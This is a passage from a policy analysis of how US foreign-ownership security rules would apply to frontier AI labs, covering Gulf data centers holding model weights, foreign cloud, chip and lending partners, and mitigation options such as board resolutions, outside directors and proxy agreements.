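The answer about weights at Microsoft's sites is an inference from Microsoft's November 2025 statement that it was using its UAE chips to provide access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Running a model requires loading its weights, so the weights can be in Abu Dhabi even if Microsoft has never given G42 a copy. Anthropic's and OpenAI's forms might show only a contract with Microsoft, an American company, so a reviewer would have to ask where Microsoft runs their models.

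Stargate UAE would show up more clearly on OpenAI's form, because G42 is a foreign provider of an important service. OpenAI would report the contracts under Question 5 and perhaps G42's bargaining power under Question 9. If OpenAI sought a facility clearance, DCSA could add G42 to the special board resolution that SoftBank's stake would probably require. The resolution would protect classified work but do little to protect the model weights in Abu Dhabi.

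OpenAI could reduce the risk by using the site only to run released models for customers. Training a new model there would also expose unfinished weights and training methods. Losing a released model would still be serious.

The UAE is also replacing the single ten-square-mile campus in Abu Dhabi with a network of smaller, hardened sites after Iran named the campus as a target, according to Reuters reporting in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026). This should limit the damage from one missile, but each extra site needs its own guards, technicians and network links. If several sites hold the same model weights, a thief can choose the least protected one.

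The Saudi plan raises a more immediate FOCI question because xAI is now part of SpaceX, which already does classified work. SpaceX would have to tell DCSA about the project if it materially changed the answers on its form. DCSA would probably require a special board resolution covering Humain as both shareholder and business partner. If Humain gained a say in SpaceX's decisions, DCSA would need to consider a stricter measure. Humain has also been considering a stock listing, according to Century, which could add owners for DCSA to check.

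### What could the host state compel?

Any government can pressure a data center in its territory by delaying building permits, limiting electricity, refusing visas to foreign technicians, or sending in police. Its courts can order a local company to hand over records. It is unclear how far Emirati or Saudi law would let officials demand model weights, and a contract with an American company does not override the powers of the state.

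The UAE has used this kind of pressure before. In August 2010, its telecommunications regulator threatened to suspend BlackBerry services because officials could not monitor the encrypted messages. It canceled the planned ban days before the October deadline, saying the services now complied with its rules. The terms were not public. The regulator had no vote at BlackBerry, which was based in Canada, but it could shut the company out of the UAE market.

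Officials might ask to inspect a server hall at an AI data center for fire safety and bring a technical team. The American operator could refuse and erase the machines remotely, but its local employees might fear arrest. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file that fits on a pocket-sized drive. Entering the building would not be enough, because officials would also need to get past the encryption and copy the file.

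In May 2024, Smith said that companies could not yet encrypt model weights while using them. Microsoft was considering a "vault within a vault", a separate locked area for the chips and weights. Nvidia's newer chips can protect data while they run a model, but only imperfectly against someone with access to the hardware. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from protected server processors using equipment that cost under $1,000. A state that controlled the building could afford much better equipment.

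In April 2025, Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft law for "data embassies", which would let some data centers operate under another country's law. Such an arrangement could make a formal Saudi demand for weights unlawful, but the protection would depend on Saudi officials respecting it in a crisis.

The FOCI definition doesn't fit host-state power well, because every multinational obeys foreign regulators somewhere and DCSA could not sensibly find all of them under FOCI. It would be better to ask how much a company would lose by refusing a host state's demand. Microsoft could afford to leave the UAE, since its planned spending there averages about $2.2 billion a year, less than 1% of its annual revenue. Leaving may be harder for OpenAI, because it looks to Abu Dhabi for money as well as data centers.

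According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, OpenAI signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi in November 2026, for uses that include government permits and the investment work of the state fund Mubadala. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, notes that regional funds were also reportedly discussing taking part in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. If they invested, OpenAI would depend on related Emirati institutions as hosts, customers and investors. DCSA must consider foreign influence as a whole, so it should assess these relationships together.

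### Has the partnership done what its supporters promised?

Supporters argue that American technology gives the Gulf a reason to move away from China, and G42 is their best example. *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* (Lim, 2024) reports that American officials valued the deal because it removed Huawei. In February 2026, US Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg told Congress that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 had cut its Chinese ties after thorough due diligence.

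The evidence that G42 moved away from China is stronger than the evidence that the UAE as a whole did. G42 gave up Chinese equipment and investments, even if its chairman kept influence over the investments. But the UAE's president visited Beijing about six weeks after the Microsoft deal and reportedly discussed cooperation on AI, and Emirati telecommunications networks still used Huawei equipment at the time of the deal. The UAE can keep G42 acceptable to Washington while doing business with China through other companies.

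The second argument is that American companies and export rules keep control of the hardware. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, says the July rule will strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). Washington knows more about G42 than it did in 2023, and the April 2027 deadline lets it threaten a strong penalty. But the government has moved from licensing individual shipments to trusting approved buyers, and it needs enough inspectors to check them. The head of BIS has said enforcement is understaffed (The Capitol Forum, 2026, *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm*).

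Critics warn that chips or knowledge could reach China. *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, cites the missile report as a reason to slow AI exports. The missile report is a good reason to distrust G42's assurances unless someone checks them. It is weaker evidence that the safeguards have failed, because the intelligence dates from 2022, two years before the assurance agreement. No one has publicly proved that chips were diverted from Microsoft's or G42's licensed UAE sites. Remote use would be harder to notice than a missing chip, since a Chinese customer could rent computing time through a company registered elsewhere.

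Senate Banking Democrats also allege that private business deals influenced the export approvals. They point out that a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49% of the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture, World Liberty Financial, days before President Trump took office. Their report is partisan, and no authority has found improper conduct. Helberg rejected the allegation, saying the United States wants to export AI chips anyway. The dispute is a reason to publish more of the safeguards, because outsiders cannot judge the approvals on their merits while the terms are secret.

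On dependence, the record so far favors the supporters. Washington has repeatedly extracted concessions from G42, which is now considering giving up majority ownership to keep its chip supply. There is no public example of Abu Dhabi forcing Microsoft or OpenAI to change a model or hand over weights. But Washington has the most leverage over G42 before the chips arrive, and the host state gains leverage over American companies as they build there. Those companies are becoming more exposed. In September 2026, Microsoft announced a technology framework with the UAE, Kuwait, Qatar and Saudi Arabia, and it plans to spend at least $10 billion in the Gulf by 2030 (Warner 2026, *Microsoft doubles down on investment in the Gulf*).

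## How would the test treat foreign cloud, chip and lending partners?

According to *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic agreed in August 2026 to rent about $45 billion of computing capacity over six years from Nscale, a London company. The machines will be in West Virginia, where foreign police cannot seize them. But a US subsidiary of a British company still counts as a foreign person on the SF 328, so Anthropic would have to report the contract under Question 5. DCSA would then have to decide whether Nscale is an ordinary supplier or has some power over the lab.

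### When does a supplier have influence?

A supplier gains influence when the lab would lose more from a dispute than the supplier would. The best-documented examples involve American companies, but the same terms with a foreign company would raise a FOCI issue.

A supplier can have influence over a lab because it is hard to replace. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), part of a newsletter that compares company filings, reports that Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic said in its amended prospectus that this computing "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under long contracts. A lab that had to replace a large supplier quickly would pay similar prices, if it could find the capacity at all.

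A supplier may also be able to cut off supply. From early 2027, SpaceX, which rents a great deal of computing capacity to Anthropic, can end its contracts with the company on 90 days' notice.

A partner's physical or technical access also matters. Under a program called Anthropic Direct, outside partners secure land and power and manage the data centers where Anthropic leases its chips (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its main cloud suppliers may "gain insight" into its business and computing needs.

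Finally, a supplier may also be a shareholder or creditor. Amazon, which rents computers to Anthropic, invested $8.0 billion through convertible notes and offered a credit line that becomes available as Amazon delivers the promised computing capacity, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The chip designer AMD plans to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic while supplying two gigawatts of chips, Forkast reports. If a foreign company had Amazon's terms, a delay in its data centers would also delay its loan, so the lab would have two reasons to stay on good terms with it.

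None of these conditions is enough alone. An electric utility is hard to replace and can cut off a lab's power, but it has little influence over what the lab does if it must serve every customer on published terms.

### Three risks with different rules

A partner could pose three easily confused dangers: it might influence the lab's decisions, copy the model weights while hosting them, or tamper with or withhold hardware. FOCI rules address influence directly. They can also limit access through technology control and electronic communications plans, but only for classified work. Hardware risks fall mainly under supply-chain rules, such as the 2018 procurement law that the Pentagon used against Anthropic.

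Withholding hardware can fall under both sets of rules. A factory that fails to deliver because of an earthquake causes a supply problem for the lab, but a factory owner who threatens to hold back chips unless the lab delays a model is exerting influence.

| Foreign partner | Influence over the lab's decisions | Access to weights | Tampering or withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | High if the lab cannot leave quickly | High, because it runs the machines | Can switch off capacity |
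| Owner of a US building | Moderate; controls renewal and some services | Lower if the tenant runs the machines, but staff may enter | Can interrupt power or cooling |
| Chip or memory maker | Usually low for any one lab | None in normal use | Highest; can delay chips or build in a flaw |
| Lender to a data center | Mostly indirect, through the landlord | None until a default | Little direct control |

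### Foreign cloud companies

Nscale's parent company is [incorporated in England and Wales], and each ordinary share will carry one vote after its planned New York listing (Rijo, 2026, *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*). The American chip designer Nvidia will hold the only non-voting shares. Other shareholders with more than 5% include Aker, a Norwegian industrial investor (杨, 2026, *AI数据中心公司Nscale公开递交美股IPO申请，英伟达持股超5%*). Britain and Norway are NATO allies, so the home-government factors favor Nscale.

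Nscale also depends heavily on Anthropic. Their contract is worth up to $44.6 billion, about 42% of the $105.8 billion in active and signed contracts reported in *Nscale's IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* (Dina, 2026). Nscale would struggle to threaten its biggest customer while trying to borrow against that customer's promise to pay.

If Anthropic used Nscale's site for work connected to a classified contract, DCSA would probably require a special board resolution naming Nscale as a foreign supplier. This is an interpretation, since no ruling is public. The resolution would do little to protect the weights, so Anthropic would also need its own rules on who may enter the building and administer the machines.

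That judgment could change with Nscale's finances. Its debt rose from $137 million in June to $5.5 billion in September, and it needs at least $30 billion more for the Anthropic campus alone. A state fund that supplied much of that money might ask for a board seat or a veto. If it got either, the fund could be making Nscale's decisions even though Anthropic's contract would still be with Nscale.

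Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, was the parent of the Russian internet company Yandex until it sold its Russian business in 2024. In September 2025 it agreed to supply Microsoft with at least $17.4 billion worth of computing from a site in New Jersey. DCSA would want proof that the break with Russia was complete. Fluidstack, a cloud company that began in Britain, is Anthropic's partner in a $50 billion plan for data centers in Texas and New York. DCSA would give more weight to Fluidstack's present owners than to its British origin.

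### American buildings with foreign owners

MGX invests in the labs and is also a data center landlord. It and its partners, including the investment firm BlackRock, have completed their purchase of the American company Aligned Data Centers and committed another $5 billion to expand it, Varghese reports.

Aligned is a foreign person only if MGX or another foreign investor controls or could control it. If BlackRock makes the decisions and MGX mainly supplies money, a lab renting from Aligned might have nothing to report. If MGX can block the budget or choose the chief executive, the lab should report the lease, and DCSA should consider it together with MGX's shares in the lab.

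A data center landlord's access to a lab's computers depends on the lease. Some landlords supply only a building with power and cooling, and the tenant installs and runs its own computers behind locked doors. Others also provide technicians who replace failed parts, which gives those technicians physical access to machines that hold the weights. A lab can reduce this risk by using its own guards and technicians and keeping the encryption keys away from the landlord.

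A lab may sign a cloud contract without knowing who will own the building it depends on. About $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda fails to secure a lease on its facility. A review that stopped at Lambda would miss the building's owner, which is a third party.

A landlord's ownership can also change after the lab moves in. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports $321.4 billion of leases that Anthropic had signed but not started by June 30, and some of Anthropic's power deals run for 20 years. Most of its big infrastructure commitments cannot be canceled, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026). A foreign fund could therefore buy a landlord whose tenant cannot end its lease. The simplest protection is a clause that lets the lab end the lease, or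 take over security, if a foreign buyer gains control of the landlord.

OpenAI may face a version of this problem with SoftBank. SoftBank agreed around the end of 2025 to buy DigitalBridge, an American firm that invests in data-center companies. One of those companies, Vantage, is building sites in Texas and Wisconsin for OpenAI's Stargate project. If SoftBank gained control of those sites, it would be OpenAI's investor, joint-venture partner and landlord.

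### Chip and memory makers

TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI processors, and SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea make much of the fast memory that sits beside them. They normally sell to chip designers such as Nvidia, which sell to the cloud companies that serve the labs. A chip maker therefore has no routine access to a lab's data center and cannot easily switch off a processor it has already delivered.

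Some of these companies also have financial ties to the labs. TSMC's investment arm bought non-voting Anthropic shares in November 2026, and SK Telecom, from the same business group as SK hynix, invested $100 million in Anthropic in 2023. In October 2025, Samsung and SK signed preliminary agreements to supply memory for Stargate. An ordinary order for memory would not raise a foreign-influence concern, but if a memory maker offered a lab scarce parts on condition that the lab give it early technical information about a new model, DCSA should treat the offer as foreign influence.

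A FOCI agreement is poorly suited to finding a hidden flaw in a chip, because outside directors could attend every board meeting without learning that someone at a factory had altered the design. The lab needs trusted suppliers, records of each part's origin, and chip testing. A special board resolution covers some of this through its quality management plan for foreign parts, but only for classified contracts.

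### Foreign lenders

Banks usually lend to a separate company that owns a data center or its chips, and take the building, equipment and rent as security. If that company misses its payments, the lenders can seize the assets or install a new operator. This gives them power over the lab's landlord, but the lab's own form might not show them because Question 6 covers only the lab's debts.

Japan's MUFG, for example, reportedly helped lead $38 billion of loans for the Vantage sites in Texas and Wisconsin. The bank probably wants regular payments and has no interest in OpenAI's models. But a lab can ask its landlord's lenders to promise to honor the lease if the landlord defaults, and to give the lab a right to reject a new operator.

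Guarantees can also reduce a lender's interest in the lab. In one arrangement, a company with about $35 billion of debt buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The American chip company Broadcom guarantees about $29 billion of that debt, so the lenders can pursue Broadcom if payments stop. No foreign lender in that arrangement is publicly known. If one emerged, its claim on Broadcom would give it less reason to pressure Anthropic.

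### How dependent is Anthropic on Nscale?

The FOCI rules give no formula for dependence, but a reviewer could estimate how much of a lab's capacity a partner supplies and how losing that partner would affect the lab. Nscale supplies none of Anthropic's capacity yet, because its West Virginia campus is due to open in the first half of 2028, so the table estimates its share of the capacity Anthropic has contracted for. The power figures for Nscale come from Kobie (2026), in *Reports*, and those for Amazon and a 401-megawatt lease in Kentucky come from Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*.

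| Measure | Nscale | Total used | Nscale's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Up to $44.6 billion | $895.4 billion of commitments of every kind | 5.0% |
| Power | 460 megawatts | 5,861 megawatts from Amazon, Kentucky and Nscale | 7.8% |
| Power, if Amazon delivers half | 460 megawatts | 3,361 megawatts | 13.7% |

The power estimates leave out Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, so Nscale's true share should be lower if their capacity arrives as planned. It could be higher if other projects fail. Reuters reported in October that Nscale and Anthropic were discussing another deal, worth about $45 billion, according to Slashdot's *Nscale, Anthropic In Talks For New $45 Billion AI Cloud Deal* (2026). The deal would raise Nscale's share by money to about 9.5%.

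Replacing Nscale would take about a year and a half if Anthropic had to wait for a new site. The Kentucky landlord, which reported its lease in July 2026, expects to deliver the space between late 2027 and early 2028. In the meantime, Anthropic would have to rent spare capacity at short notice. Its first contract with SpaceX is a rough guide to the price.

Nscale's contract works out at $7.4 billion a year, or $16 million per megawatt. SpaceX originally charged $15 billion a year for about 325,000 processors. If each used as much power as the 220,000 processors in SpaceX's 300-megawatt Colossus 1 data center, they needed about 443 megawatts in total, and the price was $34 million per megawatt. Replacing all of Nscale's 460 megawatts at that price would cost an extra $8.1 billion a year, or about $12 billion over 18 months. The 18-month total is less than Anthropic's $17.0 billion in revenue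 for the third quarter of 2026. The two contracts involve different chips, so the real premium could be much smaller or larger.

On these assumptions, a year's notice would cut the extra cost from $12 billion to about $4 billion, because Anthropic would need only six months of emergency capacity. A long notice period could therefore protect the lab better than a promise that Nscale will stay out of its decisions.

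### Anthropic, SpaceX and the Gulf shareholders

Anthropic turned to SpaceX because demand exceeded its computing supply. In May 2026 it rented all of Colossus 1, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). The deal soon grew to cover part of a second site, Colossus II, for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the total at nearly $45 billion.

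The companies have since enlarged the deal again. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Anthropic would pay up to $120.5 billion into 2029, reaching about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. Either side can end each agreement on 90 days' notice after a fixed period, which ends in January 2027 for one and March 2027 for the other. SpaceX could therefore be out of both by the end of May 2027.

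This dependence is much greater than Anthropic's dependence on Nscale. Short-term computing made up 51% of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expense in the third quarter. Anthropic did not name the seller, but the amount it spent almost matches the $5.03 billion that SpaceX received from its largest customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic. If the two figures describe the same deal and SpaceX charges twice the usual price, SpaceX supplied about a third of Anthropic's capacity.

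SpaceX told US securities regulators in June that it could easily rent the capacity to others or use it for its own models. That suggests it could afford to end the deal, although it would be reluctant to lose a customer that provides 34.5% of its revenue. SpaceX is also a rival. It was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus II in May, according to its prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026).

SpaceX is American, and Elon Musk controls its votes, so Anthropic's contract with it is not a foreign contract. The foreign connection is indirect, through the small stakes that MGX, the Saudi company Humain and other Gulf investors own in SpaceX. To influence Anthropic through the contract, one of these investors would have to persuade SpaceX to threaten Anthropic, its largest customer, and their known stakes don't give them the power to force SpaceX to do so.

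A sensible rule would follow a chain of ownership or supply only as long as each party could direct the next one or get access to the weights. On the public facts, a reviewer would trace the chain from Anthropic to SpaceX and stop at SpaceX's Gulf shareholders. The reviewer should continue if one of those shareholders could veto SpaceX's computing contracts or had engineers working at the site. Under this rule, reviewers would not have to investigate every investor in every supplier.

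The reviewer should still consider all of an investor's connections together. MGX's board discussed SpaceX's growing revenue from leasing computing capacity in October. Since MGX also owns shares in Anthropic, it could learn about a contract between the two companies from both sides if either company told it more than it told other shareholders.

Public records won't reveal every connection. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found 18 ties between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts, but the two sides named each other in only four. Anthropic's prospectus did not name Akamai, an American cloud company to which it has committed about $11.6 billion. DCSA could ask for the missing names, but journalists and shareholders usually can't.

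### Would Taiwanese chips fail every lab?

Critics of a broad test can point out that every frontier lab depends on Taiwan. Anthropic uses processors designed by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and Taiwan's TSMC makes the advanced processors for all four. If a foreign supplier being hard to replace were enough to establish FOCI, every lab would fail the test, and so would most defense contractors that use modern computers.

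The objection works against a test based on dependence alone, but the definition also requires power to direct or decide the company's affairs. TSMC has little practical power over an individual lab. To punish Anthropic, TSMC would have to hold back chips from Amazon or Google, which are among TSMC's biggest customers, and hope that they passed the shortage on to Anthropic. DCSA has already given Anthropic a clearance despite this dependence.

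A foreign cloud company can single out one lab much more easily than a chipmaker can, because it knows which machines the lab uses and can switch them off without hurting another customer. DCSA could use that difference to draw a workable line, although a lab that designed its own chips and ordered them directly from TSMC would be closer to it.

Dependence on Taiwan for chips is still a serious danger, because a Chinese blockade or an earthquake could cut off every lab's supply of new chips at once. Outside directors at Anthropic could do nothing about that. The useful remedies are more factories outside Taiwan, larger stocks of spare parts, and chip designs that more than one manufacturer can produce.

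## Which present structures would need insulation or divestment?

Based on public information, Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft could each probably satisfy the FOCI rules with a board resolution. OpenAI comes closest to needing outside directors, because its Japanese and Emirati partners are all investors, hosts and customers at once. SpaceX comes closest to needing divestment, because not all of its owners are publicly known. These conclusions could change if the companies published their shareholder lists and investor contracts.

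### A five-step procedure

| Step | Evidence it needs | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the beneficial owner | Share register, each fund's list of investors, trust documents | SpaceX's register from before its listing; who is behind many of its funds; how Mubadala and G42 divide MGX |
| 2. List its rights | Charter, investor agreements, side letters, loan terms | OpenAI's agreements with SoftBank and MGX; side letters at every lab |
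| 3. Trace its ties to a state | Who funds the investor and picks its managers; the home government's record | Any instructions that fund managers receive; US intelligence on G42 |
| 4. List the assets it could reach | Hosting contracts, building access lists, records of briefings | Who will be able to enter the planned Gulf sites; where each copy of the weights is |
| 5. Choose the lightest adequate instrument | The first four answers, and how secret the work is | Any agreements DCSA already has with Anthropic, SpaceX or Microsoft |

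To be adequate under the eCFR text, a measure must effectively deny unauthorized people access to classified information and prevent the foreign interest from harming classified work. A reviewer could start with no action and move up the list of instruments until no known route remains open. The rules do not require DCSA to pick the lightest instrument, but a heavier one costs the company more money and reduces its independence, so DCSA should have a reason for choosing it. DCSA can also combine instruments. For example, a lab could adopt a resolution for its shareholders and appoint an outside director to monitor a foreign host.

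Without the nonpublic documents that DCSA can demand, an outsider can only give a conditional verdict and name the document that would change it.

### An ordinary reading and a strict one

The ordinary reading applies the published rules to a company that wants classified work. A strict reading, which no law requires, would also protect the model weights and add two questions about each foreign party: whether the lab could readily do without it, and what that party owns in rival labs.

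Counting dependence as foreign influence is close to present practice. In Holland & Knight's *A Comprehensive Overview of FOCI Mitigation* (2024), the lawyer Marina O'Brien says that a foreign party supplying 20% or 50% of a company's revenue can exert undue influence over it. Counting an investor's stakes in rival labs has less support, because DCSA assesses one company at a time.

### Anthropic

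Anthropic's Emirati shareholders may together exceed the 5% reporting threshold. Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic* reports that Hussain Sajwani, chairman of the Dubai property company DAMAC, paid $50 million for Anthropic shares from FTX in 2024 and now values them at about $3 billion, sixty times what he paid. If Mubadala paid a similar price per share for its FTX shares, which cost nearly $500 million, and kept them all, they would now be worth close to $30 billion, or 2.3% of the company.

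MGX reported a gain of only about $20 billion on all its Anthropic shares, so Mubadala probably did not transfer all the shares it bought to MGX at the price it paid. If Mubadala still has the shares, the three investors own at least 4% of Anthropic. Their stake would be more than 5.5% of the voting class if all their shares carry votes.

None of the three is known to have special rights, and the stock listing should have ended most of the early investors' rights. A board resolution naming all three would therefore be enough under the ordinary reading. Anthropic would need a special board resolution if its British cloud supplier, Nscale, supported classified work.

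The strict reading changes little about dependence, because Anthropic could withstand losing any one of its known foreign partners. MGX's other interests matter more. Varghese reports that, besides holding stakes in OpenAI and SpaceX, MGX is developing up to three gigawatts of computing capacity in France with the French AI developer Mistral, which will have priority access. A strict reviewer would want a special board resolution denying MGX and Mubadala non-public technical information, and would require MGX to use separate staff for each developer.

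### OpenAI

Under the ordinary reading, OpenAI would probably need a special board resolution covering SoftBank and G42, or a security control agreement if SoftBank turns out to have a right to name a director.

Under the strict reading, OpenAI would need outside directors even if SoftBank has no such right. OpenAI still has to raise money privately, so its managers have a reason to please SoftBank and the Emirati groups in their other dealings. Managers could still favor a partner they need even if a resolution kept that partner out of a meeting.

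Two outside directors could review OpenAI's dealings with SoftBank and the Emirati groups, including any plan to put an unreleased model in Abu Dhabi. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the whole board, so it could add these directors without the investors' consent.

### SpaceX with xAI

A reviewer using public records would be unable to complete the first step, because the total size of the Chinese stakes is unknown. Warren and Kim's *Letter to the Department of Defense on Chinese Investment in SpaceX* cites the Delaware court records and a March 2025 Financial Times report about Chinese investors privately taking stakes in Elon Musk's companies.

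The second step is easier, because Musk controls the votes and the known fund clients have none. Under the ordinary reading, a special board resolution covering Humain, MGX and the foreign money in the funds would probably be adequate. DCSA could ask the fund managers for matching promises. Holland & Knight describes a similar arrangement for private equity funds that Americans control but foreigners partly finance, in which the cleared company and its parent each adopt a resolution.

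A strict reviewer would also trace the ownership of every fund that receives non-public information. An investor linked to an adversary would have to sell if it had received technical information or refused to identify itself. No public evidence shows that any SpaceX investor fits this description.

### Microsoft with G42

G42 has no known power over Microsoft's decisions, so the ordinary reading leads at most to a special board resolution. The strict reading leads to the same resolution, because Microsoft could afford to leave the UAE. Under the strict reading, G42 employees should also have no unsupervised access to the rooms at Microsoft's Emirati sites that hold model weights, some of which belong to OpenAI and Anthropic.

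G42 itself is a harder case. It may become a US company to keep its access to American chips. If it then sought classified work while Sheikh Tahnoon still controlled it, DCSA would probably require a proxy agreement. A strict reviewer might ask him to sell his controlling stake because of G42's past ties to Huawei and his influence over rival labs through MGX.

The author reached the verdicts in this table by applying the published rules. DCSA has not published a ruling on the foreign ties of any of these companies.

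| Company | Ordinary reading | Strict reading | Evidence that would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Board resolution; special board resolution if Nscale supports classified work | Special board resolution, with no technical information for Emirati state investors | A side letter giving MGX or Mubadala special rights |
| OpenAI | Special board resolution | Outside directors | SoftBank's and MGX's investor agreements |
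| SpaceX with xAI | Special board resolution | The same, plus tracing of funds; sale by any adversary-linked holder that had technical access or stays hidden | The share register and fund investor lists |
| Microsoft with G42 | Special board resolution at most | The same, plus access rules for weights in the UAE | The text of the assurance agreement |
| G42, if it becomes a US company and seeks classified work | Proxy agreement | Sale of control | The terms on which Sheikh Tahnoon gives up shares or votes |

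### Three invented cases

Suppose a French state fund buys 15% of a private American lab and may name one of its directors. The lab's founder holds 60% of the votes, and the lab wants Secret-level work. The fund's right to name a director matters more here than the size of its stake, and the usual remedy is a security control agreement. DCSA might ask for two outside directors, since Robert Friedman of Holland & Knight has seen boards where outside directors outnumber the investor's by two to one.

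The lab should also stop sending the French director papers on unreleased models, since the standard agreement might not cover them. If the fund gave up the seat, a board resolution would probably be enough.

If the same fund raises its stake to 55% and the lab wants a Top Secret contract, a proxy agreement would avoid two requirements. Because a foreign state would control the company, a special security agreement would require both a national interest determination and a waiver.

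The lab might still be unable to use a proxy agreement if it depends on the fund's money. Suppose it spends $12 billion a year, earns $7 billion, and gets the other $5 billion from the fund. A company under a proxy agreement must be able to survive without its foreign owner, so the lab would have to replace that $5 billion before entering one. If the lab could not replace the money, the fund would have to sell enough shares to lose control.

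A Delaware investment fund owns 2% of the lab and receives quarterly briefings on its unreleased models. DCSA discovers that the fund's money comes from a Chinese state-owned chip company, which invested through a Cayman company and hid its role. This is by far the smallest of the three stakes, but it would have to be sold. A board resolution would be inadequate because it must name the foreign shareholder and certify that the lab can keep it out, and this investor has already deceived the lab once.

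The lab should end the briefings at once, find out what the fund passed on, and require the Chinese company to sell its interest to an American buyer. O'Brien similarly distinguishes owners by nationality, saying that DCSA is likely to approve even a wholly Canadian or British-owned company with mitigation, while a very small Chinese stake is "a different story". A Chinese citizen who openly bought a few listed shares would not raise the same concern, because those shares come with no briefings.

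### Why the usual remedy fits labs badly

A defense group with a foreign parent can put its classified work in an American subsidiary and insulate that subsidiary. The barrier is then where it is needed, between the secrets in the subsidiary and the foreign influence from the parent.

At an AI lab, foreign investors own shares in the American parent, which also holds the weights and employs the researchers. A cleared government subsidiary could protect military prompts, classified documents and a model adapted for military use. But the adapted model would probably be very similar to the commercial one, so anyone who copied the parent's weights would have most of what the subsidiary was protecting.

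Researchers pose a separate problem because they take their knowledge with them when they leave, and insulating a shareholder would not prevent that. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports a shareholder group's complaint that SpaceX's listing documents did not mention an exodus of xAI's co-founders after the February 2026 merger.

The existing agreements are useful for labs in one way, because DCSA gives the government security committee oversight of export-controlled matters as well as classified ones. Kitzman describes technology control plans as protecting export-controlled information from people who are not US persons. If the government put a model's weights under export control, the committee's duties would extend to them, though the agreement would still have to cover the parent company.

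There are three ways to move the protection closer to the weights:

| Design | What it protects | What it leaves exposed | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulate the whole company | Weights, research and decisions | Weights on machines that a foreign host runs | A foreign owner with control |
| Put the weights in a separate entity | The files and the keys that unlock them | Researchers' knowledge outside the entity | Finished models, especially at foreign sites |
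| Strip special rights from investors | Briefings, board papers and vetoes | Hosting, dependence and private conversations | Minority investors |

Insulating the whole company gives the broadest protection. Under the eCFR text, DCSA can apply an agreement to all of a company's present and future subsidiaries, so an agreement with the parent could cover the entire group. Insulating the whole company would be an excessive response to a passive shareholder with 2%.

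It could also clash with a lab's own governance. If Anthropic added one outside director whom its Long-Term Benefit Trust did not elect, the trust's four directors would be only half the board. To keep the majority described in Anthropic's prospectus, the trust would need to elect the outside director or receive another seat.

A separate, American-owned entity would own the weights, hold the encryption keys and control the machines. The lab would pay the entity to use the models and would sell the service to customers. Foreign investors would keep their shares in the lab but would have no power over the entity.

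This could work for a finished model but would work poorly during training, when researchers constantly change the weights and need to examine them. The researchers would have to move to the entity too, which would then be the real lab. The investors would own little more than a sales business and would expect compensation for that.

If a lab with a controlling foreign owner plans to move its weights to another company, it should do so before signing a proxy agreement. The owner can still veto major transactions under such an agreement, and the transfer would probably count as one.

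**Stripping rights** is the cheapest option and suits most of frontier labs' current investors. The lab amends its contracts so that a foreign investor keeps its dividends and ordinary votes but gives up technical briefings, observer seats and vetoes. Managers friendly to the investor could later restore those rights, so the lab should promise the government not to do so without permission.

A lab could combine the last two options by removing MGX's special rights, if it has any, and having an American-owned entity hold the encryption keys to any model that runs in Abu Dhabi. That would protect more than a cleared subsidiary would and disrupt less of the business than a proxy agreement would, although a host with physical access might still defeat the encryption.

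### How an investor would leave

The simplest route is a voluntary sale. A shareholder in Anthropic or SpaceX can sell on the stock market once any agreement not to sell has expired. An investor in OpenAI has to find a private buyer and may need OpenAI's consent. Either way, the lab should care who buys a large block, since one foreign state fund could sell to another.

A lab can also buy the shares back. Anthropic has enough cash to buy out MGX, whose stake is probably worth less than $40 billion. OpenAI could hardly do the same with SoftBank, whose 13% stake was worth about $111 billion at OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. That is nearly as much as the $122 billion OpenAI raised in that round. A company generally cannot force a shareholder to sell unless a contract or its charter allows it.

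The government can pressure companies by refusing them contracts. The Pentagon's proposed rule in the Federal Register would also give a company 90 days to reduce a risk that officials found during a contract, and a private investor might struggle to sell a large stake that quickly. In May, the department had not yet chosen the official who could apply the rule to commercial services.

The force of a threat to withdraw government work depends on how much the company would lose. Government work provides about a fifth of SpaceX's revenue, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026). *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026) reports 2025 revenue of $18.67 billion, so that share would be about $3.7 billion a year. The threat is weaker against Anthropic because the Pentagon has already excluded its models for other reasons.

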